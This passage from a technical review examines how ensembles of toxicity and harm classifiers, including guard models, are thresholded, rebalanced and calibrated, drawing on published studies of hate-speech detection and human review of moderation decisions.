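$$p \ge \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a message is a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%. Among 21 messages with this probability, one is harmful on average. Flagging all 21 prevents one miss and causes 20 false alarms, which together are as bad as the miss.

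Elkan's full formula also allows correct decisions to have costs. This matters if flagging sends a message to a human reviewer, because the review costs the same whether or not the message is harmful. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, or 5% if a miss costs 20 times as much as a review.

A threshold of t gives a miss (1 − t)/t times the weight of a false alarm, so a developer who tunes the threshold to maximize a standard measure such as F1 also chooses this ratio. F1 is twice the number of harmful messages flagged, divided by the number of messages flagged plus the number that are harmful. Flagging one more message that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, its best threshold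 is never above 50%, a limit that Collell and colleagues also cite.

They also proved which rule maximizes macro accuracy, the average of the recalls of the classes. It divides each class's probability by how often the class occurs and chooses the class with the largest result. With two classes, this puts the threshold at the share of harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, the thresholds are:

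| Goal | Best threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 50% | 1 |
| Highest F1, if the best possible F1 is 0.8 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 20 false alarms | 4.8% | 20 |
| Highest macro accuracy | 1% | 99 |

### Why the probabilities must be trustworthy

These thresholds are reliable only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. Suppose an ensemble gives 1,000 messages a 2% probability of harm, but 10% of them are harmful. With the threshold at 4.8%, the filter allows them all, including the 100 harmful ones, which is as bad as 2,000 false alarms. Flagging all 1,000 would have caused only 900 false alarms. With a threshold of 50%, the same calibration error would not have changed any decision.

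Checking low probabilities takes many labels. If 5% of the messages near the threshold are harmful, the developer must label about 475 messages from that range to estimate the share with a standard error of one percentage point. Harmful messages outside the range do not help with the estimate.

Alternatively, the developer can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. The classifier must rank messages well, but its probabilities need not be calibrated. Elkan suggests choosing the threshold this way for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank items correctly but give extreme probabilities. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* proves that, under mild conditions, applying an empirically chosen threshold to suitable probability estimates approaches the best possible macro accuracy as the data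 grow. But the developer must repeat the search whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated probabilities they could calculate the new threshold directly.

### Training members on balanced subsamples

Many developers balance the classes before training instead of moving the threshold afterwards. EasyEnsemble, a well-known method of this kind, works as follows:

1. Keep all the harmful training items.
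2. Draw an equal number of harmless items at random.
3. Train a member on this balanced set. In EasyEnsemble, each member is itself a small ensemble.
4. Repeat with a new random draw for each further member, and combine their outputs.

With 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless items, a single classifier trained on a balanced sample would ignore 99% of the harmless items. An ensemble of ten, each trained on a separate draw, would use about 10% of them. Wallace and Dahabreh similarly average classifiers calibrated on balanced samples drawn with replacement. They report that this drastically improves performance on rare-class items without greatly affecting overall calibration.

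Balancing changes what the probabilities mean, however. Let β be the share of harmless training items that the developer keeps. Harmful items are then 1/β times as common relative to harmless ones as they are in normal traffic, so a classifier that fits the balanced data correctly gives odds that are too high by the same factor. The correction is

$$\text{true odds} = \beta \times \text{sampled odds}, \qquad p = \frac{\beta\,p_s}{\beta\,p_s + 1 - p_s}$$

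where $p_s$ is the probability from the balanced classifier. In the example, β is 100/9,900, or 1/99:

| Probability from balanced classifier | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 83% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

Flagging every message above 50% on a balanced classifier therefore amounts to using a threshold of 1%, as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Balancing can raise recall simply because it lowers the effective threshold. Elkan shows how to choose the proportion of harmless items to match how bad each error is instead. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should keep 5% of the harmless items and use a threshold of 50%. But Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods, and recommends training on the data as given and then setting the threshold according to how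 bad each error is.

Collell and colleagues apply the same advice to ensembles. They use ordinary bagging, which preserves the natural class proportions, and move the decision threshold after averaging the probabilities. The developer can choose a different threshold later without retraining.

If the members do use balanced data, the result can depend on whether the correction comes before or after averaging. Suppose two balanced members give a message probabilities of 99% and 50%. Correcting them separately gives 50% and 1%, which average 25.5%. Averaging first gives 74.5%, which the correction turns into 2.9%. With a threshold of 4.8%, the filter flags the message only if the correction comes first. The order makes no difference if the ensemble averages logits, because the correction adds the same constant, log β, to every logit. Correcting first preserves more of a single member's detection,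 but it also depends more on that member's confidence being justified, since the correction turns 99% into 50% and 99.9% into 91%.

### Where the correction fails

The formula assumes that each member's probabilities are correct for the balanced data. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) warns that not every model meets this assumption, and that applying the formula to a random forest can leave its probabilities poorly calibrated.

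Temperature scaling cannot replace the correction, because it leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged instead of lowering it to 1%. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's predictions, cannot properly calibrate a model that fits the undersampled data perfectly. This is because the correct adjustment adds log β to the logit, which a logistic regression on the raw probability cannot reproduce. A logistic regression on the logit can make this adjustment, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of log β.

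Zewen Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how much different forms of rebalancing harm calibration. The tests used random forests and gradient boosting (another way of combining decision trees) on five tabular datasets. One of the methods was SMOTE, which creates artificial rare-class examples by interpolating between real ones. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | F1 at 50% threshold |
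|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 5.2% | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Rare class duplicated | 6.4% | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| SMOTE | 6.1% | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Common class undersampled | 18.6% | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 2.1% | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Undersampling gave the highest F1 and by far the worst calibration, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have chosen it. Platt scaling improved the SMOTE models' calibration but lowered their F1, because Liu kept the threshold at 50% after changing the probabilities. The formula for undersampling does not correct the SMOTE models' probabilities, since the artificial examples also change the features of the rare class in the training data.

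Undersampling did the most damage on a dataset with 70 common items for every rare one, where it raised the ECE from 0.8% to 39.5%. Liu attributes most of this increase to the training set having only about 50 items, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave an ECE of 39.7%. But a balanced sample is also an undersampled training set, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having little data from the effect of changing the class proportions.

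### Five language models and a moved threshold

In a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Meta Learning with Language Models*, Vassilev, Jin and Hasan (2023) fine-tuned five language models (BERT, BERTweet, BigBird, Bloom and XLNet) to detect hate speech. They used the Contextual Abuse Dataset, in which about a fifth of the entries are abusive. These models are now dated, but the study reports the effect of moving the decision threshold separately from the effect of combining the models.

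Vassilev and colleagues learned a weight for each model on separate development data, then chose the threshold with the best F1 for the hateful class. They tested the result on 5,307 entries from the same dataset. They also applied it without refitting to an independent suite of 3,728 test cases, which was designed to expose weaknesses and is 69% hateful. Their results were:

| Classifier | Macro-F1, abuse dataset | Accuracy, abuse dataset | Macro-F1, test suite | Accuracy, test suite |
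|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, the best single model | 0.711 | 85.0% | 0.692 | 73.9% |
| Five models combined | 0.714 | 86.0% | 0.688 | 71.7% |
| Five combined, threshold moved | 0.722 | 85.1% | 0.690 | 74.1% |

On the abuse dataset, combining the models raised macro-F1 by only 0.003 over BERTweet's 0.711, well below the standard deviation of 0.010 between BERTweet's two training runs. Moving the threshold added another 0.008, bringing the ensemble to 0.722. BERTweet apparently kept the default threshold, so it might have achieved part of this gain alone if its threshold had also been moved. On the test suite, neither version of the ensemble had a higher macro-F1 than BERTweet, and Google's Perspective, a commercial moderation model trained on other data, scored 0.702.

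Comparing recall requires a correction to the published figures, because the values printed as recall for the single models appear to be precision. For BERTweet, the printed recall on hateful entries is 58%, which does not fit its F1 of 0.510 and accuracy of 85.0%. The following recalculation is not in the paper. An accuracy of 85.0% means about 796 errors, so F1 gives

$$TP = \frac{0.510 \times 796}{2 \times (1-0.510)} \approx 414$$

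There are 899 hateful entries, so BERTweet's recall is about 46%. Repeating the calculation for all three classifiers gives:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 57% | 46% | 311 |
| Five models combined | 63% | 43% | 231 |
| Five combined, threshold moved | 57% | 50% | 343 |

The recalculated recall agrees with the published figure for both combined classifiers. Combining the models therefore raised precision, but the combined model missed about 27 more hateful entries than BERTweet did, as expected if averaging suppresses detections made by only one model. Moving the threshold raised recall above BERTweet's at about the same precision.

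The effect was stronger when the models distinguished five categories. The rarest was counter speech, which challenges abuse and made up 0.8% of the data. The combined classifier found none of the 66 counter speech examples in the test set, yet its overall accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 80.6% for BERTweet. Setting a separate threshold for each category raised macro-F1 from 0.439 to 0.467, but recall on counter speech was still only about 5%.

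On the test suite, lowering the threshold raised recall on hateful cases from 74% to 83%, but it also reduced the share of harmless cases classified correctly from 66% to 54%. In one run, the ensemble's accuracy on messages that quote hate speech in order to condemn it fell from 60% to 41%, while its recall on hate speech disguised by extra spaces rose from 24% to 34%.

The combined scores were also unsuitable for a cost-based threshold. Vassilev and colleagues apply the sigmoid to a weighted sum of the models' probabilities plus a constant. One set of their published weights for all five models adds up to 1.83, so the logits of any two messages can differ by at most 1.83. The classifier flags nothing at the default threshold unless some messages score above 50%, and if some do, none can score below 13.8%. A threshold of 4.8% would therefore flag every message. Choosing the threshold by F1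 avoided this problem because it did not require the scores to be probabilities.

On each dataset, a pair of models scored higher than all five combined. With the moved threshold, BERT and BERTweet reached a macro-F1 of 0.726 on the abuse dataset, compared with 0.722 for all five. On the test suite, BigBird and BERTweet reached 0.709, compared with 0.690. But these pairs were identified as the best of 26 combinations from the test results, which a developer would not have had in advance. The best pair on the abuse dataset scored only 0.687 on the test suite, so a small lead on one dataset is weak evidence for choosing a particular pair.

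### Six ways to treat imbalance in guard classifiers

Newer evidence on rare harm comes from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. In October 2026, they published a comparison of six treatments for imbalance in classifiers that judge chatbot responses. The data were 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven open models. About 3.6% of the training pairs were harmful. The treatments were:

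- standard training with the ordinary log loss;
- a weighted loss, which counts errors on harmful pairs more heavily;
- oversampling, which repeats harmful pairs until they make up 20% of the data;
- undersampling, which removes harmless pairs until harmful ones make up 20%;
- weighted oversampling;
- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers and chose the treatment with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to decide between treatments within 0.02 of each other. They then set each classifier's threshold to maximize F1 on the same data. No treatment was best for all five:

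| Classifier | Chosen treatment | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Standard training | 0.683 | 64% | 76% | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 | 61% | 75% | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.885 | 75% | 88% | 0.807 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.685 | 58% | 76% | 0.655 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 60% | 72% | 0.654 |

Undersampling was not chosen for any classifier, and standard training was good enough for one. The table can't be used to rank the treatments, because each result also depends on the classifier, and Mishra and colleagues report test results only for the chosen combinations. Llama Guard 3 clearly did best, but the other four classifiers' confidence intervals overlap.

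A classifier can have a low AUPRC even when it catches most harmful pairs. When Llama Guard received only the prompt, its AUPRC was 0.052, close to the 0.036 expected from guessing. It flagged 85% of the harmful pairs, but only 7% of the pairs it flagged were harmful.

With the response included, Llama Guard detected about 218 of the 249 harmful test pairs, missed the other 31, and raised about 73 false alarms. If one miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the misses would account for nearly 90% of the total harm. A service that weighs errors this way should choose a lower threshold than the one that maximizes F1. Detecting ten more harmful pairs would justify up to 200 additional false alarms.

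These were single classifiers. Before averaging them in an ensemble, a developer should convert each member's scores to probabilities for the natural share of harmful pairs, because the treatments change the scale of the probabilities. Oversampling harmful pairs from 3.7% to 20% multiplies their odds by about 6.5. If Prompt-Guard-2 fits the oversampled data correctly, its score of 50% corresponds to about 13% in the original data, while a score of 50% from DeBERTa with standard training still means 50%. The average may still need recalibrating, and the developer should set the threshold last.

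## How much have ensembles gained in tests of harm detection?

In tests of harm detection, ensembles have usually outperformed the best single model, but the gains have ranged from zero to only about 3.5 points of macro-F1 out of 100. Most of these tests did not measure calibration. In the most detailed one that did, an average of ten classifiers was no better calibrated than a single classifier when tested on comments from a new source.

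### Ten BERT models on news comments

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.6% of which were toxic. They tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments and on a million reader comments from about 50 news sites, where about 2.5% were toxic. The news comments simulate the data a moderation service would receive after deployment, since they are more recent than the Wikipedia comments, cover other topics and contain more new words and disguised spellings. The researchers mainly compared a single BERT model with the average of ten.

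Along with the usual measures, Kivlichan and colleagues used calibration AUPRC, which tests whether a classifier is least confident where it is wrong. If p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic, the uncertainty score is

$$u = p(1-p)$$

This uncertainty score is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Calibration AUPRC measures how well the score detects the classifier's errors. Precision is the share of uncertain predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that are uncertain. Ranking the predictions at random would give a calibration AUPRC about equal to the error rate. Despite its name, the measure depends only on the order of the scores, as AUROC does.

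With ordinary log-loss training, the results were:

| Measure | Wikipedia, one model | Wikipedia, ten models | News, one model | News, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9734 | 0.9738 | 0.7796 | 0.7849 |
| AUPRC | 0.8019 | 0.8074 | 0.6689 | 0.6741 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| ECE | 2.45% | 2.35% | 1.28% | 1.41% |
| Brier score | 0.0548 | 0.0544 | 0.0246 | 0.0242 |
| Calibration AUPRC | 0.4053 | 0.4045 | 0.3581 | 0.3484 |

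On the news comments, the ensemble ranked toxic comments slightly better, but its ECE and calibration AUPRC were slightly worse. The figures are averages over ten runs without error bars, so differences this small may be due to chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that every member started from the same pretrained BERT, so their predictions differ little and averaging them changes little.

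Changing the source of the comments affected AUROC far more than adding models did. AUROC fell by 0.19 from the Wikipedia comments to the news comments, and the ensemble recovered only 0.005 of that. Accuracy and the Brier score improved on the news comments, but only because toxic comments are rarer there. A filter that flagged nothing would be right about 97.5% of the time, more often than either classifier. One that gave every comment a 2.5% probability of being toxic would have a Brier score of about 0.024, nearly the same as theirs.

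Changing the training loss also had a larger effect than averaging. A single BERT model trained with focal loss reached an AUROC of 0.8013 on the news comments, compared with 0.7849 for the ensemble of ten trained with log loss. But the single model's ECE was 19.7%. It misclassified only about 2% of the comments, so overconfidence can explain at most 2 points of that ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. Averaging ten such models raised the ECE to 20.0%, as expected when the members are already underconfident.

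Focal loss also lowered the single model's calibration AUPRC from 0.3581 to 0.3018. Kivlichan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of calibration quality, but the comparison is biased against focal loss because the error rate also fell, from 3.7% to about 2%, and even a random ordering scores lower when errors are rarer. Calibration AUROC, which does not depend on how common errors are, rose slightly from 0.941 to 0.944.

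### Choosing which comments people review

A platform can pay for only so many human reviews, so Kivlichan and colleagues also measured how accurate a classifier and its reviewers are together. The system sends a fixed share α of all comments to a reviewer, who is assumed to be always right, and the classifier decides the rest. Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. The combined accuracy is

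$$\text{accuracy with review} = \text{accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

Suppose reviewers can check 1% of a million comments. If the classifier would have been wrong on 4,000 of those 10,000, review efficiency is 40% and accuracy rises by 0.4 percentage points. Efficiency must fall as reviewers check more comments, because the errors run out. If a classifier is wrong on 3.7% of comments and reviewers check 10% of them, efficiency cannot exceed 37%.

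Platforms commonly send human reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores first. Many of these are plainly toxic, so the reviewers only confirm the classifier's label. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this order with one that starts from the most uncertain comments, at review capacities from 0.1% to 20% of comments. Reviewing uncertain comments first raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, and raised the combined system's AUROC by about 0.01 and its AUPRC by about 0.05.

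On the Wikipedia comments, this change in the order of review improved the combined AUROC more than any change of model, at every review capacity tested. The ensembles usually had the best combined AUROC for a given order, but their lead was small. A service that reviews the highest scores first could gain more by reordering its queue than by training nine more models.

On the news comments, the advantage ended once reviewers could check about 2% of comments, after which reviewing the highest scores first was more efficient. The classifiers flagged more non-toxic comments than they missed toxic ones, so a reviewer working down from the top eventually found many errors. The advantage is also limited on a platform that removes nothing without human approval, because it has to send its likely violations to a reviewer however certain the classifier is.

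The uncertainty score also assumes a decision threshold of 50%. If a service flags everything above 5%, its closest calls are near 5%, where p(1 − p) is only 0.05, so they rank far below comments near 50%, where it is 0.25. Such a service would do better to rank comments by how close they are to its own threshold. The simulated gains are probably too high, because real moderators make mistakes, especially on ambiguous comments.

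### Nine voters on German tweets

The strongest competition result for an ensemble comes from GermEval 2026, where research teams classified the same German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that took first place in all four tasks. Detecting calls to action and detecting criminal defamation were two-class tasks. In the other two tasks, teams sorted tweets by their attitude to the democratic order (four classes) and by their relation to violence (six classes).

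The system classifies each tweet by a majority vote of nine fine-tuned language models, in three groups of three. Members of a group are cross-validation models: they share a language model, training method and set of classes, and differ only in which fifth of the training data they leave out. The differences between groups are closer to those in a mixed ensemble. Some members generate the label as text, and others have an added classification layer. The language models range from 7 to 128 billion parameters.

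Steigerwald and colleagues submitted only ensembles, so nobody knows how a single member would have scored on the hidden test data. Cross-validation allows a rough comparison. In the table, the single-model column averages the published scores of the best model over its five folds, which is a calculation not made in the paper. All scores are macro-F1 out of 100:

| Task | Most common class | Best single model, cross-validation | Winning ensemble, cross-validation | Winning ensemble, hidden test |
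|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action | 90.9% | 86.6 | 87.5 | 89.56 |
| Democratic order | 87.2% | 68.2 | 71.7 | 71.63 |
| Violence | 96.8% | 54.3 | 57.2 | 54.84 |
| Defamation | 87.3% | 81.5 | 81.9 | 83.02 |

The ensemble leads by 0.4 to 3.5 points. The comparison is imperfect because the ensemble's score is computed over all tweets together, whereas the single model's is averaged over folds. This matters for rare classes, where one mistake can change a fold's score considerably. For example, only 27 training tweets glorify violence, or about five per fold. The cross-validation estimate also uses three votes per tweet, one from each group, whereas the submitted system uses nine.

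The hidden test shows the effect of adding voters more clearly. The team's first submission used two groups, with six voters in total, and the second added a third group. The score fell by 0.1 points for calls to action, but rose by 0.3 for democratic order, 1.4 for violence and 2.3 for defamation. The largest gain came on the task with the smallest training set, but four comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

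### How much of the win came from voting?

Fine-tuning contributed much more than voting. The 128-billion-parameter model gained between 7 and 36 points when Steigerwald and colleagues fine-tuned it instead of giving it an optimized prompt. Stronger voters also helped. On the democratic order task, two submissions each had nine voters in three groups, one of which was the same in both. The submission that used the 128-billion-parameter model for the other two groups scored 71.6, compared with 64.4 for the one that used models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

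The team also generated 2,634 synthetic tweets with GPT-5.4 to enlarge the rare classes, except for calls to action, but did not measure their effect. The closest the team came to testing this was a submission of twelve voters, half of them trained without synthetic tweets. It scored 1.5 points higher than the previous submission, which had nine voters, on democratic order and 0.7 higher on defamation, but 3.2 lower on violence and 0.3 lower on calls to action. Because the number of voters also changed, the comparison does not show whether the synthetic tweets helped.

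Selecting the best submission accounts for another part of the gain. The team trained 469 models, combined them into six submissions, and reported the best of the six for each task. If the team had entered only the combination with the highest cross-validation score, it would have scored 64.4 instead of 71.6 on democratic order and 51.1 instead of 54.8 on violence. On the violence task, combinations that did better in cross-validation tended to do worse on the hidden test.

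Steigerwald and colleagues attribute their success mainly to voters that make independent errors. As evidence, they cite Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between the voters that is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Alpha ranged from 0.825 on calls to action to 0.142 on democratic order, the task where the choice of voters changed the score most.

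But the low figure largely results from the design. In the winning system for democratic order, three of the nine voters had trained without the most common class, which covers 87% of the training tweets. They could never predict this class, so they had to disagree with any voter that chose it. Agreement also doesn't show whether the voters' errors are independent, because voters can agree when they are all right. Without the hidden labels, the team could not calculate how often they were wrong together.

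The last three voters could affect the result on between 3.5% and 7.1% of tweets. The first six were unanimous on about 90%, and once five of them agree, the other three cannot change the result. Where the result was still open, the last three voters changed 23% to 36% of decisions in three tasks and 71% in the democratic order task. Most changes were from the common class to a rarer one, so these voters mainly raised recall.

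In cross-validation, removing the third group lowered scores by 2.3 to 8.3 points. Some of that loss probably comes from the tie rule. With only two votes per tweet, every disagreement is a tie, and the system resolves ties in favour of the most common class. It would therefore never choose a rare class that only one group recognizes. The smaller changes on the hidden test, where removing a group still left six votes, fit this explanation.

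The system outputs only the winning class, so its success doesn't show whether it is well calibrated. The share of votes could serve as a probability, but nobody has compared it with the observed frequencies.

### Other recent ensembles

Not all winners in the previous year's contest were ensembles. Steigerwald and colleagues report that in 2025, fine-tuned German language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters won the tasks on calls to action and violence, while an average of three BERT variants won the task on democratic order.

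Guo and Chang (2026), in *YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, tested a weighted average on social media posts in up to 22 languages. The tasks were to detect polarizing posts, identify the kind of group they target, and recognize forms such as vilification and dehumanization. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, XLM-RoBERTa-large and the smaller mDeBERTa-v3-base, and gave them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, chosen on development data. The average macro-F1 over all languages was:

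| Task | XLM-RoBERTa | mDeBERTa | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizing or not | 78.8 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| Target | 56.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Form | 48.5 | 45.6 | 48.4 |

The ensemble gained a point or less on two tasks and nothing on the hardest. In the yes-or-no task, it beat both members in 13 languages, tied with the better one in two and fell below it in seven. Using the same weights for every language hurt the ensemble in Italian, where XLM-RoBERTa had 70% of the weight but scored only 52.5. The ensemble scored 59.1 there, below mDeBERTa's 66.2. A separate weight for each language might have reduced the loss, though nobody could have known in advance which member would do better in each.

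As in the news comment test, the training loss mattered more than averaging. Giving more weight to errors on rare labels raised the average score for targets from 49.2 to 52.7 on development data, a gain of 3.5 points, compared with 1.0 from the ensemble. Guo and Chang mention miscalibration in languages with little data but do not measure it.

The gains were equally small in *All together against hate* (Santos, dos Santos and colleagues, 2026), where five BERT-type models classified English tweets about football as racist, sexist, ableist or harmless. The best single model was right on 88.9% of the test tweets, a majority vote on 89.2% and a weighted average of probabilities on 89.6%. Out of about 1,600 test tweets, the vote got 4 more right than the best single model, and the weighted average got 10 more.

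The weighted average multiplies each member's probability for a class by the member's accuracy on that class, then averages the results. Santos and colleagues calculated the accuracies on labelled test data and describe only one test set. If they used the same tweets to set the weights and to test the ensemble, its score is slightly too favourable.

Besides rewarding good members, the weights favour some classes over others. RoBERTa, the best single model, was right on about 80% of harmless tweets but 91% of racist ones. If those were the only two classes, multiplying by these accuracies would label a tweet racist at a probability of 47% rather than 50%. Part of the gain over voting may therefore come from a lower threshold. Without a plain average for comparison, we can't separate that effect from the benefit of using probabilities instead of votes.

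For example, one tweet alluded to the Holocaust without naming any group. Most of the five models classified it as harmless, so the majority vote did too. The weighted average correctly labelled it racist, presumably because the models that detected the allusion were more confident than the others.

About 70% of the test tweets were hateful, because the researchers had selected them to balance the classes. Precision on such a set is far higher than it would be in ordinary traffic (see the section on rare classes). The gains were also small, as in the NIST study of five combined language models. None of these systems averages guard models, so their results don't show how far averaging would reduce the large calibration errors found in those models.

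### Calibration for different groups

A low overall ECE can hide poor calibration on comments about particular groups of people. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from the same news collection that Kivlichan and colleagues used. On 20,000 test comments, the single model had an ECE of 1.3%. Separating the comments by the group they mention gave a different picture:

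| Group mentioned | Comments | ECE | Error rate compared with no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,217 | 1.0% | |
| Women | 566 | 3.9% | +3.6 points |
| Men | 506 | 4.3% | +5.1 points |
| Christians | 474 | 4.2% | +3.8 points |
| White people | 276 | 8.7% | +19.9 points |
| Muslims | 247 | 7.1% | +9.3 points |
| Black people | 146 | 9.5% | +16.7 points |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 9.6% | +16.5 points |
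| Jewish people | 83 | 14.4% | +11.6 points |

The overall figure is low because 91% of the comments mention none of these groups. Even if the remaining 9% have an average ECE of about 6%, they can add only about half a percentage point to the total.

Surana found that every group's ECE was significantly higher than that of the other comments. Small sample sizes probably explain part of the difference. Suppose five comments fall into a bin with an average probability of 50%. The observed share of toxic comments can be 40% or 60% but never 50%, so the bin has a gap of at least 10 points even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Small groups have many bins with few comments, and in the table ECE rises almost steadily as the groups get smaller. The confidence intervals do not remove this effect, because they come from resampling the same few comments.

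The error rates, which do not depend on bins, also point to a real problem, especially for comments that mention white people, Black people, and gay or lesbian people. Many of these errors are confident predictions. When Surana set aside the 30% of predictions with the lowest confidence, the overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, but the remaining error rate was still 11 points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no group. Sending comments with low-confidence predictions to reviewers would therefore protect white people much less than other groups.

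Temperature scaling made no difference, since the best single temperature for all comments was 1. Changing the training didn't clearly solve the problem either. Giving more weight to small groups raised the gap in ECE for comments about white people from 8 to 23 points. A method that focuses on the group with the highest loss removed the significant gaps, but only by raising the ECE on all other comments from 1% to about 12%.

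### Can averaging remove an error that every member learned?

Surana did not test ensembles. However, averaging removes only errors that differ between members, so an overestimate that they all share would remain. If 10% of the comments of a certain kind are toxic and five members give them probabilities of 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, the average is 45%. The ensemble is more stable than its members but still overestimates the risk by 35 points.

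How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error the members share. In the training data, hateful comments often mention certain groups, so classifiers can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Every member trained on the same comments can learn this shortcut. Surana lists five harmless comments to which the ordinary model gave toxicity probabilities between 65% and 91%, including "His skin is white like the Clintons." Both models with modified training gave four of them at least 98%. They disagreed only on the fifth, at 90% and 14%. Averaging all three models would leave all five comments above 50%. These are selected failures of models that share a design, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

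Santos and colleagues give a similar example, a tweet urging England's women footballers to "smash the Irish". Annotators labelled it harmless, but the best single model, the vote and the weighted average all classified it as racist. The researchers warn that ensembles inherit the biases of their training data and may amplify them. A vote can amplify a bias because a mistake that three of five members make becomes the ensemble's prediction.

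In these cases the labels were right and the models failed to learn from them. Errors in the labels are harder to detect. If annotators often label a harmless dialect expression as toxic, the classifiers learn to flag it, and the prediction counts as correct when the same annotators label the test set. An ensemble could then have an ECE of zero and still be wrong about every comment that contains the expression. Only new labels from people who know the dialect would reveal the mistake.

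Majority labels introduce a related error by hiding disagreement among annotators. Suppose 60% of people would find a certain kind of joke toxic. If 11 annotators judge each example independently, the majority calls it toxic about 75% of the time, and with 101 annotators about 98%. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly is calibrated to the majority verdict, but its confidence overstates the share of people who would find the joke toxic. Averaging several such classifiers cannot recover the 60/40 split, because they were all trained only on majority verdicts.

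Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, therefore train a network on the disagreement as well as the majority label. If a is the share of annotators who call a comment toxic, they define disagreement as

$$d = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

which is 0 when the annotators are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. A comment that 60% call toxic has a disagreement of 0.8. Their system sends a comment to a reviewer if the classifier cannot rule out either label at a chosen level of confidence, or if the predicted disagreement exceeds a limit set by the moderators. A comment can therefore reach a person even when the classifier is sure of the majority's verdict. Villate-Castillo and colleagues report that learning both tasks together also improved calibration compared with learning them separately. The method needs the individual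 ratings, which many datasets discard once they have the majority label.

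## Does disagreement between members reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Disagreement reveals some unfamiliar inputs, but it is unreliable because members can also make the same confident prediction on an input unlike anything in their training data. In a direct test on photographs, a measure of disagreement detected unfamiliar images less well than a single network's uncertainty did.

Disagreement might reveal unfamiliar inputs because training pushes all members towards similar predictions on familiar inputs but constrains them much less elsewhere. Members that started from different random weights should therefore extrapolate differently. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated this by training five networks on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. Combining the networks improved the predictions most for inputs far from those points. But this problem has only one input variable, while an image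 or a message has thousands.

### Early support

The early experiments measured the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one class has a probability of 100%, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely, at 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

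Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, so every possible answer was wrong. The entropy of the predictions for letters rose as they added networks to the ensemble. It rose much more slowly when they averaged repeated runs of one network with dropout, and some of those predictions stayed almost certain. Ensembles also became less certain when networks trained on photographs of digits classified objects, and when networks trained on photographs of dogs classified other ImageNet photographs.

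The members agreed most on the letter "I", which they had never encountered but which looks like the digit 1, which they had all learned. This already suggested that disagreement can miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made a broader comparison of ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling, dropout and other methods, using images, text and advertising data. Some tests altered the inputs but kept the classes, so the researchers could still measure accuracy and calibration. Other tests used inputs that belonged to none of the classes. No prediction can be right on those inputs, so they measured only confidence and entropy.

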